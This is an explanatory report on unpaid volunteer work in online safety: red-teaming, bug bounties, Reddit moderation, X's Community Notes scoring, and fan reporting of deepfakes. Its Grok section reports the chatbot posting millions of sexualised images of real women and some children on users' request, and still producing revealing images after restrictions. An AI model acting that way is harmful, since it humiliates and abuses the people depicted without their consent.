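# Unpaid volunteer labor in AI safety and content moderation

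## What unpaid safety work is there, and who does it?

Unpaid safety work is finding, reporting, checking and repairing the harms of online platforms and AI systems without pay from the companies that run them. It can take seconds, as when a fan reports a faked video of a singer, or it can go on for years. Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism as Infrastructure*, interviewed 17 current and former volunteers who run a Facebook group for Bangladeshi students hoping to study abroad, all of whom had volunteered for at least five years. Content moderation has relied on unpaid labour for much of its history, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), and AI companies have more recently begun to let the public test their models.

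In this report, a "volunteer" is someone who does safety or moderation work for a company's product without a wage from that company, though they may earn money from somebody else. The word also implies some intention to help, which excludes much of what critics count as free labour. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, include people who solve a reCAPTCHA puzzle to prove they are human and so help train an AI system, often without knowing it. Pressing "thumbs down" on a chatbot's answer is a borderline case, because the user means to complain but probably doesn't think of it as a job.

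### The main terms

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images or accounts stay up, carry a label or come down. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text the Council of the European Union published in 2022, restricts the term to what "providers of intermediary services" do, whether by hand or by machine. Read literally, that excludes a hobbyist who deletes spam from a forum. The wider sense is more useful here, because *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers make the vast majority of content decisions on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums.

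Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that someone can fix the fault. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to American wargames of the Cold War, in which some of the army's own soldiers played the Soviet ("red") side and probed the defences. Computer security adopted the practice, and AI developers later borrowed it from that field. With a chatbot, it often means getting the model to give hateful, dangerous or false answers before an ordinary user does. The term's boundaries are still unsettled, including the distinction between red-teaming and a bug bounty.

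A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for accepted reports of flaws. HackerOne, which sells bounty services, describes such programmes in *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as compensating researchers "for their efforts". That is a little generous, because a typical bounty pays for accepted findings, regardless of the effort involved.

Triage means sorting incoming reports as real or false, and as urgent or minor. The work is more than clerical because someone has to reproduce the fault or look at the image before anyone else can act.

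A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person, made or altered with AI. The "deep" comes from the deep neural networks used to make the first ones, according to *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024). The definition in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also covers fake objects, places and events. The narrower sense fits the volunteers better because people who appear in deepfakes, and their fans, have a reason to look for copies.

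### From noticing a harm to repairing its cause

Dealing with any harm involves roughly the same steps: noticing it, reporting it, checking the report, deciding what to do, and repairing the cause. Suppose a deepfake of a singer appears on a social platform. A fan sees it and reports it. A moderator or software checks whether the video is a deepfake, and then a person or a rule determines whether it comes down. Even if it does, the tool that produced the video still works and the account that uploaded it may still be active, so repairing the cause would mean changing the tool or shutting the account.

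Software security has a more formal version of the same chain. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of software flaws. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, and remediation, then adds public announcement and installation of the fix. In this process, a finder discovers the flaw, a reporter passes it on, and the vendor validates the report, ranks it against others and writes the patch. CERT/CC notes that phases can repeat within a single case, for example when several companies receive the same report and each has to validate it separately.

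Unpaid safety work is concentrated in noticing and reporting problems, partly because of the law. The Digital Services Act imposes no general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. A hosting company is exempt from liability for illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content, or acts quickly once it does. A precise report from outside can supply that knowledge, so the company's duty to act often begins when someone submits one.

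Alipour and colleagues cite Meta's figure that AI tools, not user reports, first detected about 95% of the hate speech it removed from Facebook and Instagram. This should temper any claim that platforms find hate speech only through user reports. But the figure covers only what Meta removed, so it excludes hate speech that neither the software nor users caught.

What volunteers do after someone finds a problem depends on the type of work. Reddit's moderators check content and decide what to do about it. Reddit told California in 2024 that each forum's moderators set and enforce its rules, while the company's safety teams enforce a sitewide policy. On Community Notes, X's system for attaching short corrections to posts, users write the notes and other users rate whether they help. An algorithm shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rated it helpful. Public red-teamers mostly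 just report problems. They need the developer's permission to access the model, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that whether their findings lead to anything depends on the company's goodwill.

Repair is mostly done by paid staff, but open-source software is a big exception. Anyone may use and change its code, and many commercial products contain it. The maintainers who look after these projects often work without pay, and when a flaw turns up they have the role that CERT/CC's scheme gives to the vendor. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the industry foundation OpenSSF, tells maintainers to set out in advance how they will triage and handle reports. In effect, it asks volunteers to do work that a company would give to a security department.

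### The groups

Six groups do most of this work. They overlap, since a maintainer may also hunt bounties and a fan may also moderate a forum.

| Group | What they do | What they receive | Who makes the final decision | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans and victims | Spot deepfakes and abuse, collect evidence, file reports | Nothing, apart from the removal itself | The platform | The person depicted, other users, the platform |
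| Note writers and raters | Write short corrections and judge those of others | Nothing | An algorithm that the company runs on the raters' votes | Readers, the platform |
| Community moderators | Write and enforce a forum's rules | Usually no money; some standing and control | The moderators, within the platform's own rules | Members, the platform, its advertisers |
| Public red-teamers | Provoke AI models into harmful or false output | Experience, sometimes credits or job leads | The model's developer | The developer, its customers |
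| Bounty hunters | Find and report flaws | Money, if the company accepts the report | The company that offers the bounty | The company, its users |
| Open-source maintainers | Check reports and fix shared code | Often nothing; some have a grant or an employer's support | The maintainers, though each user of the code chooses when to install the fix | Everyone who runs the code |

The rewards are the hardest part of unpaid safety work to document. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model. Gillespie and colleagues describe the usual return for such help as "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". API credits give testers a limited amount of free use of the company's models. A job lead may be worth more than a fee to a doctoral student, but it is worth nothing to someone who doesn't want to work in the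 industry.

The benefits of volunteer moderation may also reach further than the volunteers realise. Reddit earned about 91% of its 2024 revenue from advertising, according to its annual report, and it also licenses users' posts to AI developers as training material. Moderators who keep a forum readable therefore improve what Reddit sells to both advertisers and AI developers.

### No pay, contingent pay and somebody else's pay

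"Unpaid" can describe different situations. Fans, raters and most forum moderators receive no pay at all, while bounty hunters are paid only if a report succeeds. For example, a hunter who spends 40 hours on four leads and earns $500 for one of them would make $12.50 an hour, but may make nothing if the company decides that the successful report duplicates an earlier one. The OpenSSF guide notes that people sometimes have a cash incentive not to report a flaw at all.

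Some of this work is *paid for by someone other than the beneficiary*. More than 2,000 volunteers tested large language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues list cybersecurity consultants, doctoral students and professional red-teamers among them, as well as novices and children. Many of the adults presumably had a salary or stipend from somewhere other than the company whose model they were attacking. The Digital Services Act creates a similar arrangement by requiring platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from expert organisations called "trusted flaggers". These organisations must be independent of every platform and publish a yearly account of their reports. The Act's article on flaggers provides no fee for this work, so a charity or public body usually carries the cost.

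These volunteers stop working for different reasons. Bounty hunters tend to leave when the odds of payment worsen. A flagger may stop for a reason unrelated to the platform, such as a ministry cutting a grant. A moderator who never expected money may stay through both changes but quit over an insult.

Unlike all of these people, data labellers and contract moderators are paid for their work, though very little. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) reports pay of as little as $10 a day at a TikTok contractor in Colombia, and Williams and Miceli put the pay of Kenyan workers who sorted toxic text for ChatGPT at under $2 an hour. These workers are also far more numerous, and the World Bank estimates that there are between 150 and 430 million data workers worldwide. They also have an employer they can take to court, as moderators in Kenya and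 Ghana have done.

### When help becomes infrastructure

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) counts unpaid volunteers as part of the "human infrastructure" of AI testing, along with salaried experts, outsourced contractors and gig workers. The phrase is useful, but without a test it could cover any helpful act. A workable test is to ask what would stop, and how soon, if the volunteers stopped. The answer affects how much weight to give evidence about any of the six groups, such as their numbers, their mistakes or their reasons for leaving.

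If Community Notes raters stopped rating, the algorithm would have no new votes to work with. New notes would stop appearing almost immediately, however many people or machines kept writing them.

About 30 volunteers look after the Bangladeshi group's some 226,900 members, or one for every 7,600 or so. They approve new members, review posts and screen out scams for people about to make expensive and sometimes irreversible decisions. If all 30 stopped, applications to join would pile up within days and nobody would check the advice, but Facebook would hardly be affected. The volunteers are infrastructure for the members but not for the company, so the test has to specify whose service is at stake.

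Reddit relies on volunteers for most of its community moderation. In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*, a disclosure under a California law on social media, the company stated that moderators do most of this work "without involvement from Reddit" and called this the most scalable solution it had seen. Deccan Herald's *Reddit's biggest risk is its reliance on unpredictable users* cites a company filing for the figure of 60,000 moderators active each day in December 2023, compared with 2,013 full-time employees, or about 30 moderators per employee. A year later, Reddit reported that its staff had grown only to 2,233. Estimates of what the moderators' work is worth range from $3.4 million a year to $3 billion. Reddit's annual report for 2024 also lists "actions or inactions by our volunteer moderators" among the things that could disrupt its communities. This is weaker evidence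 than the California statement, which describes how the site works. Companies list many possible risks in annual reports, and this one appears in a long list alongside badly placed advertisements.

Some moderation would continue even if Reddit's volunteers walked out. Alipour and colleagues examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit forums and found that automated accounts had taken 44% of them. These bots would presumably keep running for a while without human moderators, but they would do the job badly. In 93% of disputes where a bot acted first and a human had the last word, the bot had removed a comment and a human then restored it. An early effect of a walkout might therefore be that legitimate comments disappear unnoticed, in addition to whatever abuse the bots fail to catch. The sampled forums lean towards politics and controversy, and the records end in November 2022, so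 the exact shares may not hold for other forums or later periods.

AI developers don't seem to depend on public red-teaming. If the 2,000 volunteers had stayed away from DEF CON, no chatbot would have gone offline, and the developers would still have had their own testers and contractors. They would have lost some variety in who was looking for problems, which matters for harms that engineers tend not to think of. Bounty hunters are harder to classify, since a company with a strong security team might lose little without them and a small one might depend on them almost entirely.

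The test should include "how soon" because the harm from losing maintainers can be delayed. If the maintainers of a widely used software library quit tomorrow, every product that contains it would keep running, possibly for months. Then someone would report a serious flaw with no maintainer there to read the report.

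## How does crowd fact-checking decide which corrections appear?

Community Notes shows a correction only when volunteers from different political camps agree on it. This protects against the larger or busier camp deciding which posts carry a correction, as it could under a simple vote count, but it also means that most of the notes volunteers write never appear.

### From sign-up to display

A new contributor needs a verified phone number and an account in good standing that is at least six months old. X told Canadian legislators that it admits applicants every week in a "fair and randomized process" (openparliament.ca). About 1.1 million people had enrolled by March 2025, according to *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

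Newcomers can rate notes but can't write them. Twitter set out this rule in 2022 in *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, before the company became X and the programme became Community Notes. Each contributor starts with a "rating impact" of zero, which rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status. They can write notes once it reaches five, but can temporarily lose that right if their notes repeatedly end up as "not helpful". By March 2025, about 405,000 contributors could write notes, a little over a third of those enrolled.

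A writer picks a post, indicates whether it is misleading, and adds a short explanation, nearly always with a link to a source. In roughly a quarter of notes, the writer argues that the post needs no correction, and only other contributors see those notes. Ordinary users can also request a note, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed one for only 12.5% of the 1.91 million posts with requests. Since February 2026, an AI system has also drafted a note when a contributor requests one, and contributors then rate and improve the draft (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026).

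A proposed note stays hidden from the public while contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". To speed up rating, X puts some notes in a "Needs Your Help" tab and sends alerts about them, favouring recent posts that it expects to spread widely. A contributor's ratings don't count until they have made at least 10, and X also filters out contributors whose helpfulness scores fall too low. This keeps out people who vote carelessly or in bad faith, but contributors also lose standing when they are right about a note that most raters misjudge, and newcomers can earn the right to write notes by guessing how others will rate.

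A note with a high enough score appears under the post for everyone. X does not edit the note, and it takes no action on the post unless the post breaks another rule. The post's author gets an alert once the note has been up for six hours, and people who liked, reposted or replied to the post get one after 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). The author can ask for another review but can't take the note down.

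Later ratings can still remove a note after it appears. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that became visible about three hours after a contributor proposed it. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then urged its followers to vote the note down, and it lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Such reversals seem uncommon, since Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that notes mostly stayed up once they had appeared.

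### The scoring model

X first converts each rating to a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then fits a model that tries to predict every rating from four terms:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The overall mean is how readily raters call notes helpful on average. A rater's leniency is how much more generous that person is than the others, so a "helpful" rating from someone who likes everything adds little. The note's helpfulness is the part of its support that doesn't depend on who is rating it, and X mainly uses this number to decide whether to show the note.

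The last term accounts for partisanship. Each rater and each note has a viewpoint, represented by a positive or negative number. The term is the product of these two numbers, so it raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ.

The system estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, with no data on their politics. Meta's *Community Notes* page illustrates Meta's version with three people who watch the same sports videos. Two usually find notes on football videos helpful, and the third usually doesn't. If all three like a new note, the third person's approval is the informative one.

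On X, the division is mostly political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the estimated viewpoints with the politicians users follow, and found that the model captured the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had an estimated viewpoint on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

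According to *Community Notes by X*, each user rates only a small fraction of notes, so the model has very sparse data. X's software searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings it has. If one camp rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, no single helpfulness value can match both sets of ratings, but the viewpoint product can, because it raises the prediction for one camp and lowers it for the other. The software also penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness and leniency than for viewpoint. When either viewpoint or the other two values could explain a pattern of support, the model therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint.

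Under the basic rule in X's published code, a note appears if its helpfulness score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). The live system has further filters, but the simple model accounts for most of what it does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted the model themselves and found that, in random pairs of one note that X had shown and one that it hadn't, the shown note had the higher helpfulness score about 92% of the time.

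A small example with invented numbers shows how the rule differs from a vote. Eight people from camp 1 (viewpoint +1) and two from camp 2 (viewpoint −1) rate the same two notes. The overall mean is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 (eight raters) | All "helpful": average 1 | Half "helpful", half "somewhat helpful": average 0.75 |
| Camp 2 (two raters) | Both "not helpful": average 0 | One "helpful", one "somewhat helpful": average 0.75 |
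| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 in camp 1 and 0 in camp 2. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 give these values, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For note B, a helpfulness of 0.55 and a viewpoint of 0 fit both camps, since 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75. Note A has the higher plain average because camp 1 has more raters, but only note B appears because note A's helpfulness is below 0.4.

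Rater leniency can also change the result. If everyone who rated note B had a leniency of 0.2, a helpfulness of only 0.35 would account for the same ratings, and note B would stay hidden too. In practice, X estimates all these values together from millions of ratings, so ten people's ratings would never determine the result this simply.

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so it would pass a false note that pleased both camps and could reject an accurate one that annoyed either. In practice, approval from both camps and accuracy do seem to go together. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between the notes X selects and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) still objects that the system measures success only by whether people with different perspectives found a note helpful.

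### How many notes appear

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes were never published. Truong and colleagues similarly report that 8.3% of notes from January 2021 to January 2025 were published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure is higher, at 11.97%, mainly because they excluded notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X never intends to show. Including those notes lowers the figure to just under 9%.

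The share has also been falling, from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025, according to Truong and colleagues.

Most notes that never appear are left undecided rather than rejected. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 85.22% of notes never got a verdict, and raters agreed that only 2.81% were unhelpful. A note that fails to appear usually stays at "needs more ratings" indefinitely, which may discourage the volunteer who wrote it more than a clear rejection would. Contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

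The design produces this result in two ways. First, a note on a divisive subject tends to attract support from one side, and the model attributes that support to the raters' viewpoint. In the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.7% of all US notes. The figure for notes about scams and impersonation was 39%. Political posts drew 76.6% of all ratings, so most of contributors' effort goes to notes that are less likely to be rated helpful.

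Second, the system needs many ratings from the right mix of people. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's code on simulated ratings of notes whose helpfulness they knew in advance. When 2,000 simulated raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. They then copied the much sparser pattern of real ratings, in which the average rater judges fewer than 1% of notes. The algorithm now left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. The two simulations differed in other ways too, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap, but the results suggest that many unpublished notes are helpful ones that too few people rated.

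The reason the published share fell after March 2024 is less clear. Notes needed agreement across camps from the start, so that requirement alone can't explain the decline. Contributors may have written more notes than raters could keep up with, or started writing notes on more divisive posts, but the published shares alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What a displayed note does to a post

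Chuai and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of what happens once a note appears. They collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts that had received at least one proposed note between October 2022 and June 2024. They then matched posts whose notes appeared with posts whose notes didn't, using features such as the topic and the author's following. This left about 41,000 posts for the main comparison.

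The study used a "difference-in-differences" design, which compares the change in reposts after a note appeared with the change in the matched posts over the same hours. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the notes' effect, because reposting slows over time anyway. Reposts fell by 62.0% more in the posts with notes. The effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. A later version of the study, summarised on the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* page, reports an average of 61.2%.

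This is fairly strong evidence for a study without random assignment. The two groups followed the same path in the hours before the notes appeared, and a placebo test found no comparable drop. But the matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Notes appear only when both camps accept them, and the ones that appear may well be the most convincing corrections of the clearest falsehoods. Showing all the hidden notes would probably cut reposts by less than 62%.

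X claims that a note reduces resharing by 50–60%, so the independent estimate is, if anything, slightly more favourable. Both figures cover only reposts made after the note appears. In Chuai and colleagues' data, half of the notes that appeared did so more than 18.1 hours after the post. Posts that eventually carried a note received, on average, half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when the note appears, removing 62% of the rest reduces the total by only about 12%. Most posts with a proposed note never show one.

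This helps explain a result that *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes as curious. The same research team that found the drop of about 60% also found, in a separate analysis, that introducing Community Notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation on X. Both findings can hold because a note can work well on the post that carries it, while the programme does little to the total because there are too few notes and they appear too late. Notes may have become a little faster since: Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median delay of 15 hours and 17 minutes in early 2025, though their sample covered every language and so isn't strictly comparable. Faster notes also had a larger effect, cutting later reposts by 68.0% when they appeared 4 to 8 hours after a post, compared with 46.1% when they took 20 to 24 hours.

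Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts, though most leave them up. Chuai and colleagues found that 17.3% of posts with a displayed note disappeared, compared with 9.8% of those without one. Another study, by researchers at the University of Rochester and two other American universities, found a smaller effect. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only contributors could see it.

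Being corrected also doesn't seem to make users post misleading content less often afterward (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026). Volunteers therefore have to correct repeat offenders one post at a time, and each new post needs its own writer and raters.

### Meta and TikTok

Meta adopted the model in 2025 for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). People there can sign up, but no notes will appear and the professional fact-checkers will stay in place until Meta judges that the system works well.

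The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that expansion could be risky in some places, including countries with repressive governments. That advice is hard to reconcile with testing in Nicaragua and Venezuela, although a test that publishes no notes is less dangerous than a launch.

The rules on Meta's *Community Notes* transparency page, as updated in September 2026, resemble X's. Contributors need a six-month-old account, and their ratings count only after they have made 10 ratings. But they can only choose "helpful" or "not helpful", and can't change a rating afterwards. A note's status can change during its first two weeks and then locks. Paid advertisements can't receive notes. Meta also promises that a note won't limit how widely people can see or share the post, so any effect on the post's spread must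 come from readers' own choices.

If a contributor leaves Meta's programme, their published notes disappear, and Meta permanently deletes them after 30 days. The programme therefore relies on volunteers to keep existing corrections visible as well as to write new ones, and it loses both when a prolific writer quits.

TikTok's version, called Footnotes, opened to American users in July 2025 with nearly 80,000 approved contributors. In *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*, Presser (2025), then TikTok's head of operations, describes a bridging system like the others, applied to short videos. He presents it as an addition to the company's professional fact-checking, which TikTok kept. Only approved contributors can rate a footnote before it becomes visible, but any American user can rate it afterwards. Indicator reviewed a sample of proposed footnotes at the launch in *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's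 Footnotes so you don't have to* and doubted that the feature would be a great success.

Truong and colleagues report that both companies adopted X's core algorithm. Outsiders can't check how either one uses it, because neither gives researchers access to its data or its working system. X publishes its code, the notes, their ratings and each note's status, and almost everything known about how well crowd fact-checking works comes from that release. Meta stated in September 2026 that it was still working out how best to share such information. In 2025 it announced that contributors had written about 15,000 notes in the first months and that about 6% had appeared. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rest were bad notes or good ones that too few people rated.

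## What happens when fans and victims have to police deepfakes?

A Community Note can correct a false claim, but a sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. The obvious remedy is to take the image down, which often starts with a report from a fan or the victim.

### The Taylor Swift images

Sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift began spreading on X on 24 January 2024. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours, according to a Verge report quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. X then suspended the verified account behind it. NBC San Diego gives a lower count of 27 million views in 19 hours, perhaps because the outlets took their figures at different times.

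Copies kept circulating after the suspension, and The Daily Dot found some that had been visible for more than six hours. Fans were organising at about the same time. Matilda, a 21-year-old in London, told The Washington Post that the images had "consumed" her feed on Thursday morning. She soon joined an 80-member group chat called "taydefenders", whose members shared the images they found so that others could report them. Other fans posted ordinary pictures of Swift with the phrase "Protect Taylor Swift", so that people searching for the deepfakes would find those instead. On Friday morning, X said it was removing every image it had identified and acting against the accounts responsible. Over the weekend it temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name.

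NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports that some fans credited mass reporting with bringing the images down. They may be right, but nobody outside X can tell which reports, if any, led it to act. By Thursday the company also faced press coverage and public criticism from a US senator, which could also have prompted the removal. The harmless pictures probably came too late to affect the best-known post, since The Mary Sue's *Swifties Take Action After Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn of Taylor Swift Spreads* describes them as a reaction to the post staying up for 17 hours.

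Matilda's own reports are better evidence, though they come from one person. Some of the most-shared posts she reported came down, but X told her that others didn't break its rules. "It seems hit and miss," she said. Her reports may not be why those posts came down, because many other people had presumably reported them too, and X's staff had almost certainly seen them.

Taylor Swift's fans clearly changed what people saw when they searched, by posting thousands of new pictures. No study measured whether fewer people found the deepfakes as a result. Some of the fans' posts may also have drawn attention to the images they were trying to bury, because they protested with the hashtag #TaylorSwiftAI while the phrase "Taylor Swift AI" was trending on X with links to the images.

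The Mary Sue argues that Swift's huge following seems to be the only reason X removed her images, because X had failed to remove deepfakes of the actress Xochitl Gomez, who was 17. The contrast is troubling, but Swift's images also had tens of millions of views and worldwide press coverage, either of which might have led X to act without organised reporting by fans.

### Fan reporting in South Korea

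The Swift groups formed in a day, but Korean entertainment companies have made the same work routine. In 2023, SM Entertainment opened a reporting centre called KWANGYA 119, after Korea's emergency number for fire and ambulance services. By 2024, HYBE, the company behind BTS, had a portal with a category for deepfakes. Fans find abusive posts and submit evidence such as links and screenshots, and the company decides whether to request removal or take legal action.

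A court case needs more evidence than a takedown does. A platform can remove a post if it has the link, but investigators also need to know what the post contained and which account published it. The link alone may be useless once the poster deletes everything. In 2025, Korean police made arrests over deepfakes of K-pop performers in cases that drew partly on fans' reports. Arrests have a more lasting effect than removing one copy because they can stop the person who makes the images.

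The portals also change who benefits from the fans' time. An entertainment company earns money from its performers' reputations and would otherwise have to pay staff to do more of the searching. But it contributes lawyers and a permanent place to send evidence, which a group chat doesn't have. The arrests don't show how many reports produced no result, so it's hard to judge how efficiently the portals use this unpaid work.

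### Could reporting have kept up with Grok?

Two years after the Swift case, X's own chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualized deepfakes. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X where users can ask it to alter photos. From late December 2025, they flooded it with requests to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

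Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

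The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were more than three million sexualised images, based on a random sample of 20,000 images. Its total is higher partly because it also counted men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Neither method could determine whether the person in each image had consented, so both totals may include some pictures that users requested of themselves. The scale is still very large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

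Volunteers could not have kept up with these images by reporting them one by one. At the lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or nearly 140 a minute. Each of the 80 members of taydefenders would have had to file 2,500 reports a day. A much larger group might have managed to file them all. At two minutes per report, 1.8 million reports would take 60,000 hours, or about 830 people working eight hours a day for nine days. Swift could probably find that many volunteers, but many of the women in the Grok images seemed to be ordinary users of X. The company would also still have had to review every report while users kept requesting more images.

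On 8 January, X restricted image creation with Grok to users who paid for certain premium features, which cut the number of images significantly. The following week it announced that nobody could use Grok's account on X to create pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

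Reports and complaints may have helped to stop the flood of deepfakes from Grok, but only indirectly, by persuading somebody with power over Grok to change it. Women protested publicly about pictures of themselves, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. It isn't possible to separate the effect of the victims' complaints from that of the threat of legal action.

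### Copyright against nudity: the audit of X

When reporting an image is the only option, the choice of reporting form can matter greatly. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this by posting deepfakes on X and reporting them in two ways. They used AI to create nude pictures of five women who didn't exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse-image searches that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts.

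The researchers then posed as the women and reported the pictures, using X's form for non-consensual nudity for five of the accounts and its copyright form for the other five. The main messages were nearly identical. The nudity reports read "This is a photo of me", the copyright reports read "I own the copyright to this photo", and both asked X to remove the picture immediately. The copyright form also required legal statements, and X had asked for more information when the team tested a shorter version beforehand.

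| | Copyright report | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Action against the accounts that posted them | Temporary suspension of all five | None |

The difference is too large to be chance, though 25 reports per group overstates the amount of independent evidence because X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. Low view counts can't explain the gap because the copyright posts were just as obscure, though X might have given the posts low priority because they averaged only about eight views each.

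The most likely explanation is the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice, but in 2024 no federal law required X to remove a nude deepfake. As Li put it in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit covered only one platform and only pictures of young white women, so it doesn't show how other companies would respond or whether X treats other victims differently.

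Copyright is still a poor solution for most victims. The copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may own her selfie but not a picture a friend took of her. With a deepfake, she may not be able to tell which photos the software drew on. X's complaint form also asks for her full name and street address, and X passes the details in the complaint to the user who posted the image, so she may have to tell her abuser where she lives to get the picture removed.

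The team also found that reporting one copy left the others online, even those posted by the same account, so a victim or fan had to find and report each copy separately.

### Who may use each channel

There are now two further routes, one European and one American. The Take It Down Act became law in the United States in May 2025, and platforms had to comply with its removal rules from 19 May 2026.

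| Channel | Who can use it | What they must supply | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Usually any user | A link or the post itself, and a reason | No fixed number of hours |
| US copyright notice | The copyright owner or an agent | Identity and contact details, the original work, a legal statement and a signature | "Promptly" |
| EU trusted flagger | An organisation that a national regulator has approved | The exact location and an explanation of why the content is illegal | Priority handling, but no fixed number of hours |
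| Take It Down request | The person depicted or an authorised agent | A signature, the location, a statement about consent and contact details | 48 hours |

Trusted flaggers are the only channel in the table designed for people who report on others' behalf as a regular job. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator can withdraw an organisation's trusted-flagger status if too many of its reports are wrong. A victim can bring her case to such an organisation and let it deal with the platform, and fans could also send it what they find. But the platform still decides whether the content is illegal, and priority in the queue doesn't guarantee removal by a set time. The approved organisation also needs the staff to take the case.

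The Take It Down Act sets a firmer deadline of 48 hours, but fewer people can trigger it. A valid request must come from the person depicted or their authorised agent, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains. If the Act had been in force in 2024, the members of taydefenders could have told Swift's representatives about images they found, but couldn't have triggered the deadline. A Korean entertainment company with a performer's authorisation presumably could, which would make its fans' reports more useful on American platforms.

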